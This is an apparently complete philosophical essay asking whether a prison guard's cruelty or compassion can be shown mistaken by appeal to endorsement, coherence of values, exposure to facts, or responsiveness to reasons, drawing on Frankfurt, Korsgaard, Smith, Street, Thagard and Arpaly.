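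One difference between them may be that Pike's teachers lied to him about prisoners, while Cole's grandmother told him the truth. Frankfurt can accept that this matters, because he thinks people should correct what they care about by learning more about it and about themselves. Pike might lose his taste for beatings if he got to know a few prisoners. But Frankfurt thinks that once people have learned all they can, there is nothing else to get right. If Pike learned every fact about the prisoner and still sided with his cruelty, Frankfurt could not correct him any further.

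### Whether Lund has to take a side

Lund endorses both his cruelty and his pity, so he is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. If ambivalence is itself a defect, he may have a reason to take a side, though nothing has yet shown which one.

Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will" and thought it as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs. He thought a person with a divided will is bound to defeat himself, because he pursues conflicting aims and achieves neither. He also objected that there is no truth about what an ambivalent person really wants, and that such a person lacks the freedom of an undivided will. He accepted that circumstances sometimes make ambivalence reasonable, but only as a necessary evil.

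Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, replies with the example of Sally, who is choosing a career. She would find philosophy fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give far more to charities she cares about. She identifies with both aims. Frankfurt exaggerates if he means that she can't get anywhere, since she could become a philosopher and have mixed feelings about it for the rest of her life. Perhaps she would succeed more often if she were single-minded, but that is a question for psychologists. Even if she would, rationality doesn't require people to use the most effective means to their ends. A professor who wants more students isn't irrational if he decides against promising everyone good grades, even if that would be the most effective way to attract them.

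Michael Bratman has used Frankfurt's idea to explain why people should be coherent. On his view, people have a reason to govern their own lives, and they can do so only if there is an answer to where they stand. Someone who intends an end but not the means he knows it requires seems to be both for the end and against it. There is then no clear answer to where he stands, so he isn't governing himself in that part of his life.

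One of Brunero's two objections is that people can be incoherent while knowing exactly what they endorse. He imagines intending to propose changes to a graduate programme, knowing that he has to circulate a draft first, but getting so distracted that he never intends to write it. In this example, he is furious with himself, and everything he values favours the changes. Cole could be in the same position if he intended to report the beatings but never got round to planning the letter.

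The other objection is about ambivalence. If self-government requires a place where one stands, then Sally has a reason to become wholehearted about one career or the other. That reason would have to be weighty, because Bratman wants it to explain strict rules of coherence. Yet Sally seems to be responding sensibly to two worthwhile aims, and nobody would criticize her for it. Brunero thinks Bratman might be able to limit the reason so that it doesn't apply to people like her, but any limit would need its own justification.

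Even if Bratman is right that Lund ought to take a stand to govern himself, Lund could do so by disowning his cruelty, as Cole did, or by disowning his pity, as Pike did. Both would resolve his ambivalence equally well.

### When mixed feelings are better

Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* goes further than Brunero and argues that ambivalence is often better for a person than wholeheartedness. It looks for common patterns in which an ambivalent person would be worse off if he became wholehearted.

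Their main example is John, who grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he came to care just as deeply about animals. When he goes home for the summer, he wants to join the hunt and also wants not to, and he identifies with both desires. If he disowned one of them, he would probably go on feeling it, and living with a desire that seems alien might be more painful than being torn. He would also be betraying something he values, because caring about both is part of who he is. When he talks to the hunters or to his fellow activists, he thinks they are missing something.

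Feldman and Hazlett also answer Frankfurt's complaints about ambivalence. They argue that if there is no fact about what John really wants, that need not be bad for him, just as a man's life doesn't get worse while he is going bald and there is no fact yet about whether he is bald. An undivided will may be a kind of freedom, but not every kind of freedom improves a life, as with the freedom of living alone on a desert island. Ambivalence can also hurt, but something that hurts, such as exercise, need not be bad for a person overall.

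These arguments are convincing about John but less so about Lund. Feldman and Hazlett think John's ambivalence is valuable mainly because it makes him responsive to two real goods, his community's traditions and the welfare of whales. Lund's pity responds to the prisoner's pain, but it is far from clear that his cruelty responds to anything good, and he can't find out by checking whether he identifies with it. Lund does share John's other difficulty, since he might be miserable if he disowned his cruelty and still felt it every day. That would be a reason to expect the change to be hard, but the same would be true if he disowned his pity.

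Feldman and Hazlett ask only what is good for the ambivalent person, but the prisoner has an interest too. He would be safest with a guard who wholeheartedly sided with pity, but he would rather have Lund than Pike, since Lund's pity has at least some influence on how hard he decides to hit.

Ventham and Coninx argue that in suicide prevention it can sometimes help to foster a person's ambivalence instead of trying to remove it. Someone set on dying becomes more divided if he starts to want to live as well, and that division may keep him alive. A chaplain who persuaded Pike to stop being ashamed of his pity would likewise make him more ambivalent, and most people would think the change an improvement. Frankfurt could agree that it was better on the whole, but he would still have to count Pike's new division as a disadvantage.

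### A guard who is at peace with his cruelty

Pike is not yet at peace, because he still feels the pity he has disowned. If it wore off completely, as he hopes, he would want the prisoner to suffer, want to go on wanting it, and feel no inner resistance. On Frankfurt's account, he would then be wholehearted and his will would be free. Frankfurt says this kind of unity is "purely structural" and implies nothing about what the person wants.

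Frankfurt does think some wholehearted people are irrational. He discusses Hume's claim that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference has made no mistake in logic, but Frankfurt calls him volitionally irrational, meaning he is willing to make a choice that other people could never bring themselves to make. He says the same of anyone who loves death, disability or misery for its own sake.

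A defender of the five-step argument can't easily add cruelty to this list, because Frankfurt bases it on what human beings can't help caring about, such as staying alive, being healthy, having some contact with others and not suffering constantly. Pike cares about all of these for himself. He is indifferent or hostile to them only when they concern the prisoner, and history suggests that human beings are capable of that. His choices are evidently not unthinkable to him, though they would be to most of us.

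Frankfurt accepts that other people may care about things that require them to harm or destroy what we love, and that there may be no convincing basis for calling either them or us rationally defective. In that case, he says, we may have to keep away from them or fight them. He adds in a note that a conflict within one person can be equally irreducible, and that the person must then either cut themselves off from part of themselves or put up with the turmoil.

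Endorsement can still show that Cole's cruelty is alien to him, so a friend who helped him resist it would be helping him live as he wants to live. The friend could say this without first proving that cruelty is wrong. But an officer who helped Pike get rid of his pity could truthfully say the same. A guard's endorsement shows only which motive is alien to that guard. Step 5 is the broader claim that cruel values are incoherent in anyone who has them, including a man who has sided with his cruelty and no longer feels sick.

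## Settling the conflict by the unity of all the agent's values

Pike, the guard who is ashamed of his pity, endorses his cruelty, so we can't appeal to what he endorses to argue against it. But he has other values too. He may love his daughter, enjoy his friends' company, take pride in being tough and hate being lied to. Some philosophers would judge his cruelty by how well it fits with everything else he cares about, or by whether he would still have it after learning all the facts and thinking them through.

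Fitting together, in this sense, takes more than an absence of conflict. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, give the example of someone who believes that it is raining, that a dropped egg will break, and that Washington is the capital of the United States. These beliefs neither conflict nor support each other. If she instead believed that it was raining, that rain makes the streets wet, and that the streets were wet, the first two beliefs would support the third. Pike's cruelty to prisoners and his love for his daughter might likewise neither conflict nor support each other. To condemn his cruelty on grounds of unity, someone would have to show that his other values rule it out.

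### Plato's tyrant and Korsgaard's constitution

Plato thought that only a just person could be unified. In the *Republic* he divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite, and calls a person just when each part does its own work and reason rules. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, treats this as the most demanding version of the ideal of an undivided mind, in which a person knows through reason what is valuable, and reason brings their feelings and desires into harmony with it.

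Plato ranks five kinds of soul, each matching a kind of city. LibreTexts, an online textbook library, summarizes the ranking as a decline from the best soul to one that loves honour, then money, then freedom, and finally to a tyrannical one. In the tyrannical soul, a lawless craving has enslaved everything else. Plato thinks such a person is the least able to do what he really wants, and is full of regret.

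Earlier in the *Republic*, Socrates argues that even a gang of robbers needs some justice, because robbers who constantly cheated each other could never carry out a robbery. He then says that injustice within one person likewise leaves him unable to act. But the robbers only have to be fair to one another, and they can treat their victims as badly as they like. In the same way, a cruel man needs motives that work together, which could include patience, self-control and a good memory for grudges.

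Plato would deny that reason could rule such a man. In his view, reason loves the truth and can come to know what is good, and a person with that knowledge wouldn't want to torture anyone. If this is right, cruelty fails because it conflicts with knowledge of the good, and unity alone would not rule it out.

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) develops a modern version of Plato's claim. She contrasts two models of the soul. On the combat model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are forces fighting for control, and the guard beats the prisoner if his cruelty wins. On the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs, like the offices of a state. Passion proposes the beating and reason decides whether to go ahead. What the guard does counts as his action only if it comes from him as a whole,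 rather than from some force within him. It is a good action if he chooses it in a way that unifies him.

This may describe a guard who lashes out in a rage and can't explain it afterwards. Pike could object that when he feels a cruel urge to beat a prisoner, he considers it calmly and approves it on the principle that prisoners at his mercy ought to suffer. To condemn him, Korsgaard has to show that nobody can unify himself by following such a principle. She relies on Kant's test of whether a person could will his principle as a law for everyone. Pike would hate to be at the mercy of another man who followed his principle. Still, he can admit that his captor would have just as good a reason to beat him, and do his best never to be captured. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent ought to take her queen and still hope that he doesn't notice.

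Korsgaard answers that reasons are not private in the way chess players' aims are. She thinks that if Pike's pain gives him a reason to avoid it, it gives other people a reason too, and their pain gives him one. Her case therefore depends more on this claim about reasons than on the idea of a unified person.

### Whether everyone would end up with the same desires

In the 1990s, Michael Smith connected unity with reasons more directly. On his account, you have reason to do whatever you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, meaning that you had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and had made your desires as coherent and unified as you could. Suppose a guard wants people to be gentle with his son, his neighbour's children and injured dogs. He might find that a general desire for gentleness towards anything that can suffer would explain and justify these desires.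 He could then adopt the general desire and drop whatever conflicts with it, including his wish to hurt the prisoner.

Smith adds that everyone who reasoned in this way would converge on the same desires, whatever desires they started with. If they would not, he thinks there are no reasons of the kind that people take themselves to be arguing about. So cruelty fails his test only if fully rational people would converge on the same desires and those desires would not be cruel.

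Smith finds some encouragement in the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for example about slavery. This is evidence that reflection can lead people to agree. But most of the people who changed their minds about slavery presumably already cared somewhat about others, and many had believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what someone who started out wanting others to suffer would come to value. And the guard in the example could instead have unified his desires under a general desire for gentleness towards his own community and its animals. That desire would justify all three of his particular desires just as well, without extending to the prisoner.

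Brunning questions why anyone should want unified desires. Smith's argument compares desires with beliefs, but a belief isn't better just for being part of a coherent set. People want their beliefs to be true, and desires have no obvious counterpart to truth. Satisfaction is one possibility, but Brunning argues that unified desires are easier to satisfy only in some circumstances, and that some harm the person who has them. Someone whose desires all serve a single neurotic need, for example, may be miserable.

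The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar problem for people who doubt that there is any moral truth. A map of a real coastline can't be right if it contradicts itself, but if ethics is "map-making with no territory", it is much less clear why contradictions matter. They could say they simply like consistency, but Carlsmith replies that it would then be one value among many, to be weighed against the others. In that case, Pike might value consistency much less than he values beating prisoners.

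### Brandt's test by exposure to the facts

In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't require a person's desires to be unified. He called a desire rational if it would survive what he termed cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade. In this process, the person repeatedly imagines the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises or scolds them or uses moral language to influence them.

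The idea makes most sense for desires that people have picked up by accident. For example, someone bitten by a dog in childhood may want to avoid all dogs. If she often pictured how friendly most dogs are, she might gradually stop wanting to. Pike may have picked up his contempt for prisoners in a similar way, and if he spent a few weeks picturing this prisoner writing to his mother, he might stop wanting to hurt him.

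Cruelty in general would fail the test only if every cruel desire depended on mistakes or associations that the facts could undo. This seems unlikely. A man who enjoys making prisoners suffer already knows the most relevant fact, that they are suffering, and imagining their pain more vividly might only increase his pleasure.

Pity might not survive Brandt's test either. The policemen of Battalion 101 were repeatedly and very vividly exposed to what they were doing, and many of them became less distressed. Their case doesn't show that pity would fail the test, because they were also influenced by orders, comrades and alcohol, and the test excludes that kind of influence. But therapists also use repeated exposure to treat phobias, and it often works. If it can reduce a fear of spiders, it might also reduce a horror of wounds, and perhaps some of the concern for the wounded.

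Allan Gibbard objected that a desire can fade under this treatment without being irrational. If he vividly imagined what goes on in people's insides while they eat, he might no longer want to have dinner with them, but that wouldn't show it was irrational to want to have dinner with friends. Likewise, a nurse who pictured every detail of a child's burns before each shift might lose her desire to clean them, even though that desire was good.

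### An ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard also described the hardest case for all of these standards, an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer. He makes no errors of fact or logic, and all his other aims fit this one. He eats well because he needs strength for torture, and he is polite when politeness brings victims closer. He feels no pity that could oppose his cruelty, and his cruelty never makes him sick.

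If a Caligula with no values opposed to his cruelty is possible, he is at least as unified as Plato's just man. His cruel desires would survive Brandt's test, since he already knows the facts and likes them. Smith has to say either that Caligula has overlooked something that would change his desires, or that fully rational people do not all converge on the same desires.

Sharon Street accepts that Caligula is possible and that he makes no mistake by the standards of his own values. She defends Humean constructivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, together with the facts. Caligula values other people's suffering above everything else, so on this view he has a reason to torture them. Street's view doesn't require anyone to tolerate him, and most people's values give them excellent reasons to lock him up. She also warns against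 confusing him with ordinary cruel people, who usually care about many things that count against cruelty.

In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure defends a version of Street's view with more emphasis on how people have developed morality together over time, and he adds a standard of coherence. This standard may help someone criticize a confused man like Pike, but not Caligula, who by definition meets any standard of coherence.

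Street supports her position by asking people to imagine strange agents in detail. One is Derek Parfit's man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his pain unless it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was obviously irrational. Street replies that if the man doesn't mind the pain when Tuesday comes, he may be like a Buddhist monk who detaches himself from the heat of burning coals, which makes him seem less irrational.

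A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), argues that this description changes the case, because a man who can detach himself on Tuesdays may not really suffer then. To remove this complication, it has him choose between two experiences. In the first, a machine makes him suffer intensely on Tuesday while he believes it is Wednesday, so he can't detach himself. In the second, he suffers moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the first, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

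This is a good reply, because if a man can be perfectly coherent and still irrational about Tuesdays, coherence isn't all there is to rationality, and Caligula might be irrational too. But the first man ignores pain that he will feel himself, merely because it falls on a Tuesday, whereas Caligula never feels his victims' pain. Someone could therefore consistently think that the first man is irrational and Caligula is only evil.

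### The Kantian reply

Kantians deny that Caligula is coherent. In lectures published in 1996, Korsgaard argued that anyone who acts must treat some of his desires as reasons, and that a desire becomes a reason only because he, as someone who can reflect and choose, takes it to be one. So if Caligula values anything, even torture, he must also value his own capacity to reflect and choose, which she calls his humanity. Korsgaard accepts that this doesn't yet give him duties to anyone else. To show that he must also value his victims' humanity, she needs the further argument that reasons are shared.

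Street attacks the claim that an agent must value his humanity. The claim could mean that there is a reason to value it whatever anyone values, but Kantians who want to build morality out of the agent's own point of view can't start from a moral truth of that kind. Or the claim could be true by definition, as it is true by definition that a parent must have a child. That truth gives nobody a reason to have children. Similarly, a creature that didn't value its humanity would fail to be an agent, rather than being a bad agent who had ignored a reason.

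Some Kantians respond with an argument about means that goes back to Alan Gewirth. Anyone who wants an end has a reason to take the steps necessary for it, as Street herself accepts. Most such reasons disappear if the person gives up the end. But some things, such as being alive, are necessary for any end. Even a person who wants to kill himself has to be alive to do it. So every agent has a reason to protect whatever he needs in order to act, and changing his ends doesn't remove it.

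This answers Street's objection fairly well, since it derives a reason that all agents share from a principle she accepts. But the reason concerns Caligula's own life and freedom. To extend it to his victims, Gewirth argued that Caligula must claim a right to his freedom because he is an agent, and must therefore grant the same right to every other agent. Caligula can decline to claim this right, because although he needs other people not to interfere with him, he can arrange that with walls and bodyguards.

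The Kantians have therefore shown at most that Caligula is committed to looking after himself. They need to show that he is incoherent unless he cares about everyone's freedom, but a man who makes no claims on anyone seems able to be coherent without caring about it.

### The realist reply

Moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone values, can grant that Caligula is coherent. They say his values are still false, just as a conspiracy theory can be false even if all its parts support each other. For them, it is no defence that he makes no mistake by his own standards, because those standards are wrong.

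Street answers that realists then have no good reason to think their own values are the right ones. Countless sets of values are possible, and each would seem correct to a coherent person who held it. She compares a realist, who thinks only one set matches an independent truth, to someone who holds one ticket in an enormous lottery and is sure he has won. Realists can reply that we know lottery tickets have equal chances because we know how lotteries work. Nothing comparable shows that "torture is good" is as likely to be true as "torture is bad", and few people would start by assuming the two are equally likely.

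Realists can give that reply if they are entitled to use their moral beliefs from the start. But Caligula can use his too, so the reply will not persuade him. Realists who give it also abandon the proposal that unity can settle the conflict, since they are now judging his values by whether they are true.

Even proving the realists right might not change what Caligula does. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if there are moral facts and people know many of them, that knowledge "does not settle what to do". Caligula could agree that torture is in fact wrong and still ask whether to torture someone. Many realists would say that anyone who really understood that he ought not to do it would see the question as closed. But Doyle and Huck both act against what they think they ought to do, which at least makes the question seem open.

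### Scoring two sets of values

Philosophers often leave it vague how one set of values could be more unified than another. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) made the idea precise enough to calculate. They divide a set of elements, such as beliefs or goals, into those a person accepts and those he rejects. Two elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which is satisfied if he accepts both or rejects both. Two elements that clash have a negative constraint, which is satisfied if he accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint is weighted by its strength. A division's score, *W*, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the most coherent division has the highest *W*.

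Thagard and Verbeurgt do not discuss cruelty. The example that follows applies their method to a guard with five attitudes, and its weights are invented:

- Compassion supports love of family (2).
- Cruelty supports pride in hardness (2).
- Cruelty supports love of power (2).
- Cruelty and compassion exclude each other (3).

The weights add up to 9, so no division can score more than that. Six of the 32 possible divisions are in the table.

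| Accepts | Rejects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion, family | Cruelty, hardness, power | 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Cruelty, hardness, power | Compassion, family | 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Cruelty, hardness, power, family | Compassion | 0 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| Compassion | Cruelty, hardness, power, family | 0 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| All five | None | 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| None | All five | 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 |

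The compassionate man in the first row and the cruel man in the second both get the highest possible score. Each satisfies some constraints by rejecting values together. The compassionate man gets 4 points for rejecting cruelty along with the pride and love of power that go with it, and the cruel man gets 2 for rejecting compassion along with love of family.

The tie doesn't depend on the weights. If someone swaps everything he accepts with everything he rejects, the same elements are still on the same side as each other, so he satisfies exactly the same constraints as before. Every division therefore ties with its mirror image. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) call this the symmetry property in *Chapter 6* of a textbook on cognitive science, and point out how odd it is for beliefs. A person who rejected everything she now believes and accepted everything she now rejects, including that the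 Moon is made of cheese, would be just as coherent as before.

The same method shows how two people could reflect carefully and never converge, although Smith expected them to converge. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a simple procedure that accepts or rejects elements one at a time, and they warn that the result can depend on the order. Suppose a guard begins by accepting his cruelty. He then accepts pride in hardness and love of power, which add 2 points each, rejects compassion, which adds 3, and rejects love of family, which adds 2, for a total of 9. If he had begun by accepting compassion, the same procedure would have led him to reject cruelty, also with a total of 9. Either way, he could feel that reflection had confirmed what he valued at the start.

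Better procedures evaluate all the elements together, but they can break an exact tie only by chance or by a rule that favours one side. With many elements, even finding the best division is hard. A hundred attitudes allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists think there is no efficient method. Approximate methods can find a division that scores close to the best one, but Blokpoel and van Rooij note that the two may look nothing alike.

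### What could break the tie

Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid the problem by favouring some elements over others. In what they call a foundational problem, the person must accept the favoured elements. In a discriminating problem, accepting them earns extra points, but he can still reject them if they fit badly enough with the rest. In science, the favoured elements are the results of observation and experiment. Since these results depend partly on how the world is, a theory that fits them has a better chance of being true than one whose parts fit only each other.

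In the guard's case, an extra point for love of family would put the compassionate division ahead by 10 to 9. An extra point for pride in hardness would put the cruel division ahead by the same margin. So the result depends on which attitude deserves the point. The guard's nausea can't settle that, because an officer could count it as weakness and give the point to pride in hardness.

Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that connecting coherence with anything outside it is even harder in ethics than in science. They hope that ethical judgements can gain some objectivity from the factual beliefs they are tied to, and in some cases this works. Suppose Pike's cruelty also supports, with a weight of 1, his belief that the prisoners are dangerous. He then observes that they are harmless. This contradicts the belief with a weight of 1 and adds a further point because it is an observation. The best compassionate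 division now scores 12 and the best cruel one 11. Caligula's cruelty isn't tied to any such belief, so no observation about his victims would have this effect.

### Whether most people have more to lose by giving up compassion

The unity of a person's values may favour compassion in ordinary people, even if it doesn't in Caligula. Love, friendship and raising children all involve caring how someone else feels, and a person who lost all compassion would probably find many such relationships harder. Most people probably have more attitudes tied to compassion than to cruelty. But cruelty is also tied to other attitudes, such as loyalty to violent comrades, a wish for revenge and anger on behalf of victims. Love of family can support either compassion or cruelty. Himmler, for example, appealed to saving the sons of German mothers to justify working other women to death. The comparison also depends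 on whether we count loyalty to five friends as one attitude or five.

Adding more ties makes no difference if no element is favoured. If the guard has eight friendships that each support compassion with a weight of 2, the compassionate division rises to 25. The cruel one also rises to 25, because the cruel man can reject the friendships along with compassion.

Numbers matter only if the guard is going to keep his other attitudes whatever happens, which is more realistic than supposing that he might stop loving his family to tidy up his mind. Let *c* be the total weight of the attitudes that support compassion and *k* the total weight of those that support cruelty. The clash between the two still weighs 3. The guard then has these choices:

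| What he does | Score | Original guard (*c* = 2, *k* = 4) | With eight friendships (*c* = 18, *k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up cruelty | *c* + 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Gives up compassion | *k* + 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Keeps both | *c* + *k* | 6 | 22 |

The original guard scores highest by giving up compassion and keeping his love of family, like a man who beats prisoners all day and is affectionate at home. With eight friendships, he would lose far more by giving up compassion, but he scores highest by keeping his cruelty as well, like Lund, who stands by both motives. Pride and love of power support his cruelty with a combined weight of 4, while its conflict with compassion has a weight of only 3. No number of friends would change that. Giving up cruelty is the best choice only if *k* is less than both 3 and *c*. Without the love of power, for example, *k* would be 2, and the guard with eight friendships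 would score 21 for giving up cruelty and 20 for keeping both.

Someone might object that keeping both motives shouldn't win, because an undivided mind is better. The method already counts the division against Lund by withholding the 3 points, so the objection must be that division should count for more. Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence against this ideal in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*. Even if they are wrong, a larger penalty for division would not by itself determine which motive Lund should drop. He would have to give up whichever had the weaker ties.

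If most people's cruelty does have weaker ties than their compassion, then a chaplain could tell most cruel guards that they would lose less of what they care about by giving up cruelty than by giving up compassion. That might be true and persuasive, but it would only be a fact about how most human beings happen to be, and it could change. A training camp that taught recruits to take pride in hardness, and gave them friends who admired it, would raise *k* and lower *c*, and a recruit could then give up his compassion without miscalculating.

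## Settling the conflict by reasons: whether cruelty or compassion fits its object

One proposal is that when cruelty and compassion conflict, the mistaken motive is the one that responds badly to the reasons there are. A recruit who gives up his compassion at a training camp may have correctly worked out what his own values favor and still be wrong not to care about a prisoner's pain. If that pain is a reason not to hurt the prisoner, a recruit who sees it and doesn't care is ignoring a reason, however well his values fit together.

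### Emily leaves chemistry

Nomy Arpaly argues that people's feelings sometimes respond to reasons their judgement has missed. A blog post, *acting rationally* (2019), retells her main example. Emily is doing a PhD in chemistry and judges that she should finish it. But she is unhappy and unmotivated, because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't suit her interests. She has noticed these things but never considers them when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse and thinks she is being irrational. A few years later, settled in another job, she understands why she left.

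Emily acted against her own judgement, which most philosophers would call irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily was more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, where she writes that following one's judgement can be significantly irrational when going against it would be only trivially so.

Arpaly argues that people often act for reasons without deliberating, so Emily's decision to quit needn't have been just luck, even though she couldn't have named a good reason that day. A tennis player has no time to think about a return, yet we call it brilliant. People also change their minds without deliberating, after long exposure to evidence. Arpaly calls this dawning. In a second version of the story, Emily simply realizes at the end of her third year that she should leave.

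These examples show that people can act for a reason without deliberating about it, but Emily's case is harder because she thinks quitting is a mistake, whereas the tennis player doesn't think that about her shot. Emily's later explanation could also be a story that makes a lucky impulse look wise. If she would have been content in a programme that suited her, her unhappiness probably was a response to the poor fit.

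The Texas prison guard may have been like Emily. He kept explaining away his physical reactions to executions until he found he couldn't go on. Doyle, who judges that he ought to strike a prisoner but can't bring himself to, may be like her too. When he deliberates, he thinks only about what prisoners deserve, but he has also seen that this one is terrified, and that may be what stops him. Under the narrow-scope rule, which requires him to intend whatever he judges he ought to do, his mercy is irrational. Arpaly could say that obeying the rule would be even more irrational.

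The guard who beats a prisoner and is sick afterwards may likewise be registering the man's suffering as a reason against what he did. This depends on what made him sick. If his own nosebleed would have made him just as sick, he can learn nothing about the prisoner from his reaction. And even when someone's distress is a response to a real reason, other reasons may outweigh it. A burned child's pain is a reason not to clean the wound, so a nurse whose hands shake afterwards may have noticed something true, even though she was right to clean it.

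### Doing right while believing it wrong

In 1999, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called it "inverse akrasia" when someone does the right thing by acting against their own judgement. Their best-known example is Huck, who protects Jim while believing he ought to turn him in. Doyle is another example if it is right to spare the prisoner.

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, describes the opposite case, in which someone does wrong by following a mistaken judgement against what they most deeply care about. His example is a young admirer of Ayn Rand who believes in selfishness but is habitually kind. When she notices the mismatch, she summons her willpower and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a charity. Rudy-Hiller thinks she is to blame, even though the refusal doesn't express what she really cares about. In the same way, if Doyle forced himself to strike, he couldn't excuse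 the blow by saying he was gentle at heart.

There are four possible combinations of judgement and action, and if the beating is wrong, they have these names:

| Judges that he ought to | What he does | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Spares the prisoner out of pity | Inverse akrasia |
| Strike | Strikes, overcoming his pity | Inverse enkrasia |
| Spare | Strikes out of cruelty | Ordinary akrasia |
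| Spare | Spares him, overcoming his cruelty | Ordinary self-control |

The man in the last row shows why nobody should simply trust feelings over judgement. He badly wants to hit the prisoner, and only his judgement stops him. An officer who believes that the beating is right would describe the same four men but swap the names, so that the man who strikes out of cruelty becomes the inverse akratic, whose healthy instinct has overcome a sentimental principle. To show that the officer has the names backwards, we have to show that the beating is wrong.

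Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, notes that Arpaly herself would warn people against blindly following their instincts. Arpaly also says she isn't advising anyone to act against their judgement. If Doyle decided that his reluctance was wiser than his principle, he would have changed his judgement, and acting on his reluctance would no longer go against it.

Harman thinks some advice follows anyway. People who feel inclined to go against their considered judgement shouldn't assume that the inclination is irrational, because they may have noticed something they haven't put into words. She adds that an inclination deserves closer scrutiny if it matches a motive the person disowns. This is sensible for someone who knows she is too fond of power, but Pike, the guard who is ashamed of his pity, would scrutinize his pity and leave his cruelty unexamined. Harman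 recognizes this difficulty and points out that people can also be wrong about which of their motives are unhealthy.

### Objections to inverse akrasia

In *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, Hinchman (2012) denies that acting against one's judgement is ever rational. He thinks Arpaly treats the judgement as fixed and asks only whether to follow it. But Doyle could also give up the judgement. Once we include that option, any argument that he would be wrong to strike becomes an argument that he should stop judging that he ought to strike.

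Hinchman tries to keep what he thinks is right in Arpaly's view by allowing people to reason from their reluctance to act on a judgement to the conclusion that they should give it up. Doyle might think, "I find I can't do this, so perhaps I was wrong about it." Niko Kolodny's test rules this out, because a missing intention has no content to reason from. Hinchman thinks Doyle's change of mind can count as reasoning if it comes from reasonable self-mistrust, but not if he merely forgets his judgement or drops it in confusion.

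This describes Doyle well, but Marsh could try the same thing. Marsh judges that he ought to spare the prisoner but finds that he intends to strike, so he begins to suspect that his judgement was soft-hearted. Both move from a missing intention to a change of judgement, so if only Doyle's mistrust is reasonable, the difference must lie in what each is responding to.

Inverse akrasia can also have causes that have nothing to do with morality. Holton points out that fear, habit or a wish to fit in could lead someone to do the right thing against his judgement. If Doyle spares the prisoner because he faints at the sight of blood, he fits the definition just as well as if he had acted out of pity. Arpaly and Schroeder's praise for Huck also requires that he act for a moral reason without realizing it. Holton calls this moral blindsight and doubts that anyone has described a realistic case.

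Mark Twain's childhood may come close. When he was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man for doing something awkwardly. The victim died within an hour. In a passage that Holton quotes, Twain recalls that he knew the man had a right to kill his slave, yet the killing seemed pitiful and "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. Through this feeling, the boy seems to have noticed what everyone had taught him to overlook. But he already felt that the killing was wrong, so he wasn't blind to the moral character of his feeling. He also wrote this down half a century later, long after slavery had ended.

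*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* instead attributes such cases to what Bernard Williams called moral incapacity. On this view, Doyle lacks the motivation to strike because of his moral sense of who he is. His failure to strike might then be better evidence of how he sees himself than of whether he has noticed the prisoner's pain.

Someone can respond to a good reason and still respond to too few reasons. Harman imagines two people, Olivia and Trudy, who each give an unwanted cookie to Annabelle because it will make her happy. Olivia is an ordinary kind person, but Trudy is obsessed with Annabelle and would have hurt other people to please her. Trudy acts on a good reason, Annabelle's happiness, but Harman thinks Trudy deserves no praise. Yet if people had to respond to everything that makes an action right in order to deserve praise, hardly anyone would deserve it. A guard who spares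 the prisoner he knows by beating a stranger instead is rather like Trudy. His pity responds to a real reason, but the stranger would be right to complain about it.

### Schopenhauer on tormentor and victim

On Arpaly's view, the guard's distress can be a response to another person's pain. But Schopenhauer thought that a tormentor's remorse reveals that he and his victim are the same being.

In §65 of *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer argues that a wicked man is wrong to think himself separate from his victims. He holds that separate individuals exist only in the world as it appears to us, in space and time, and that behind the appearances is a single striving force, which he calls will. The wicked man is convinced of his separateness and regards other people as masks with nothing real behind them. But in remorse he has what Schopenhauer calls a secret presentiment that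 the separation is an illusion and that he is both tormentor and tormented. On this view, the will has failed to recognize itself and is harming itself. In remorse the man also sees how violently he clings to life, including the frightful side of it that he sees in his victims.

Schopenhauer explains cruelty in a similar way. Intense desires mostly go unsatisfied, so a person full of them is in torment, and the sight of someone else suffering relieves him a little. If Schopenhauer is right that a single will underlies everyone, the cruel person is trying to reduce his pain by causing himself more of it.

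Applied to the guard, the argument would run:

1. The guard feels remorse for beating the prisoner.
2. The guard and the prisoner are really one will, appearing as two people.
3. His remorse is a dim perception of this.
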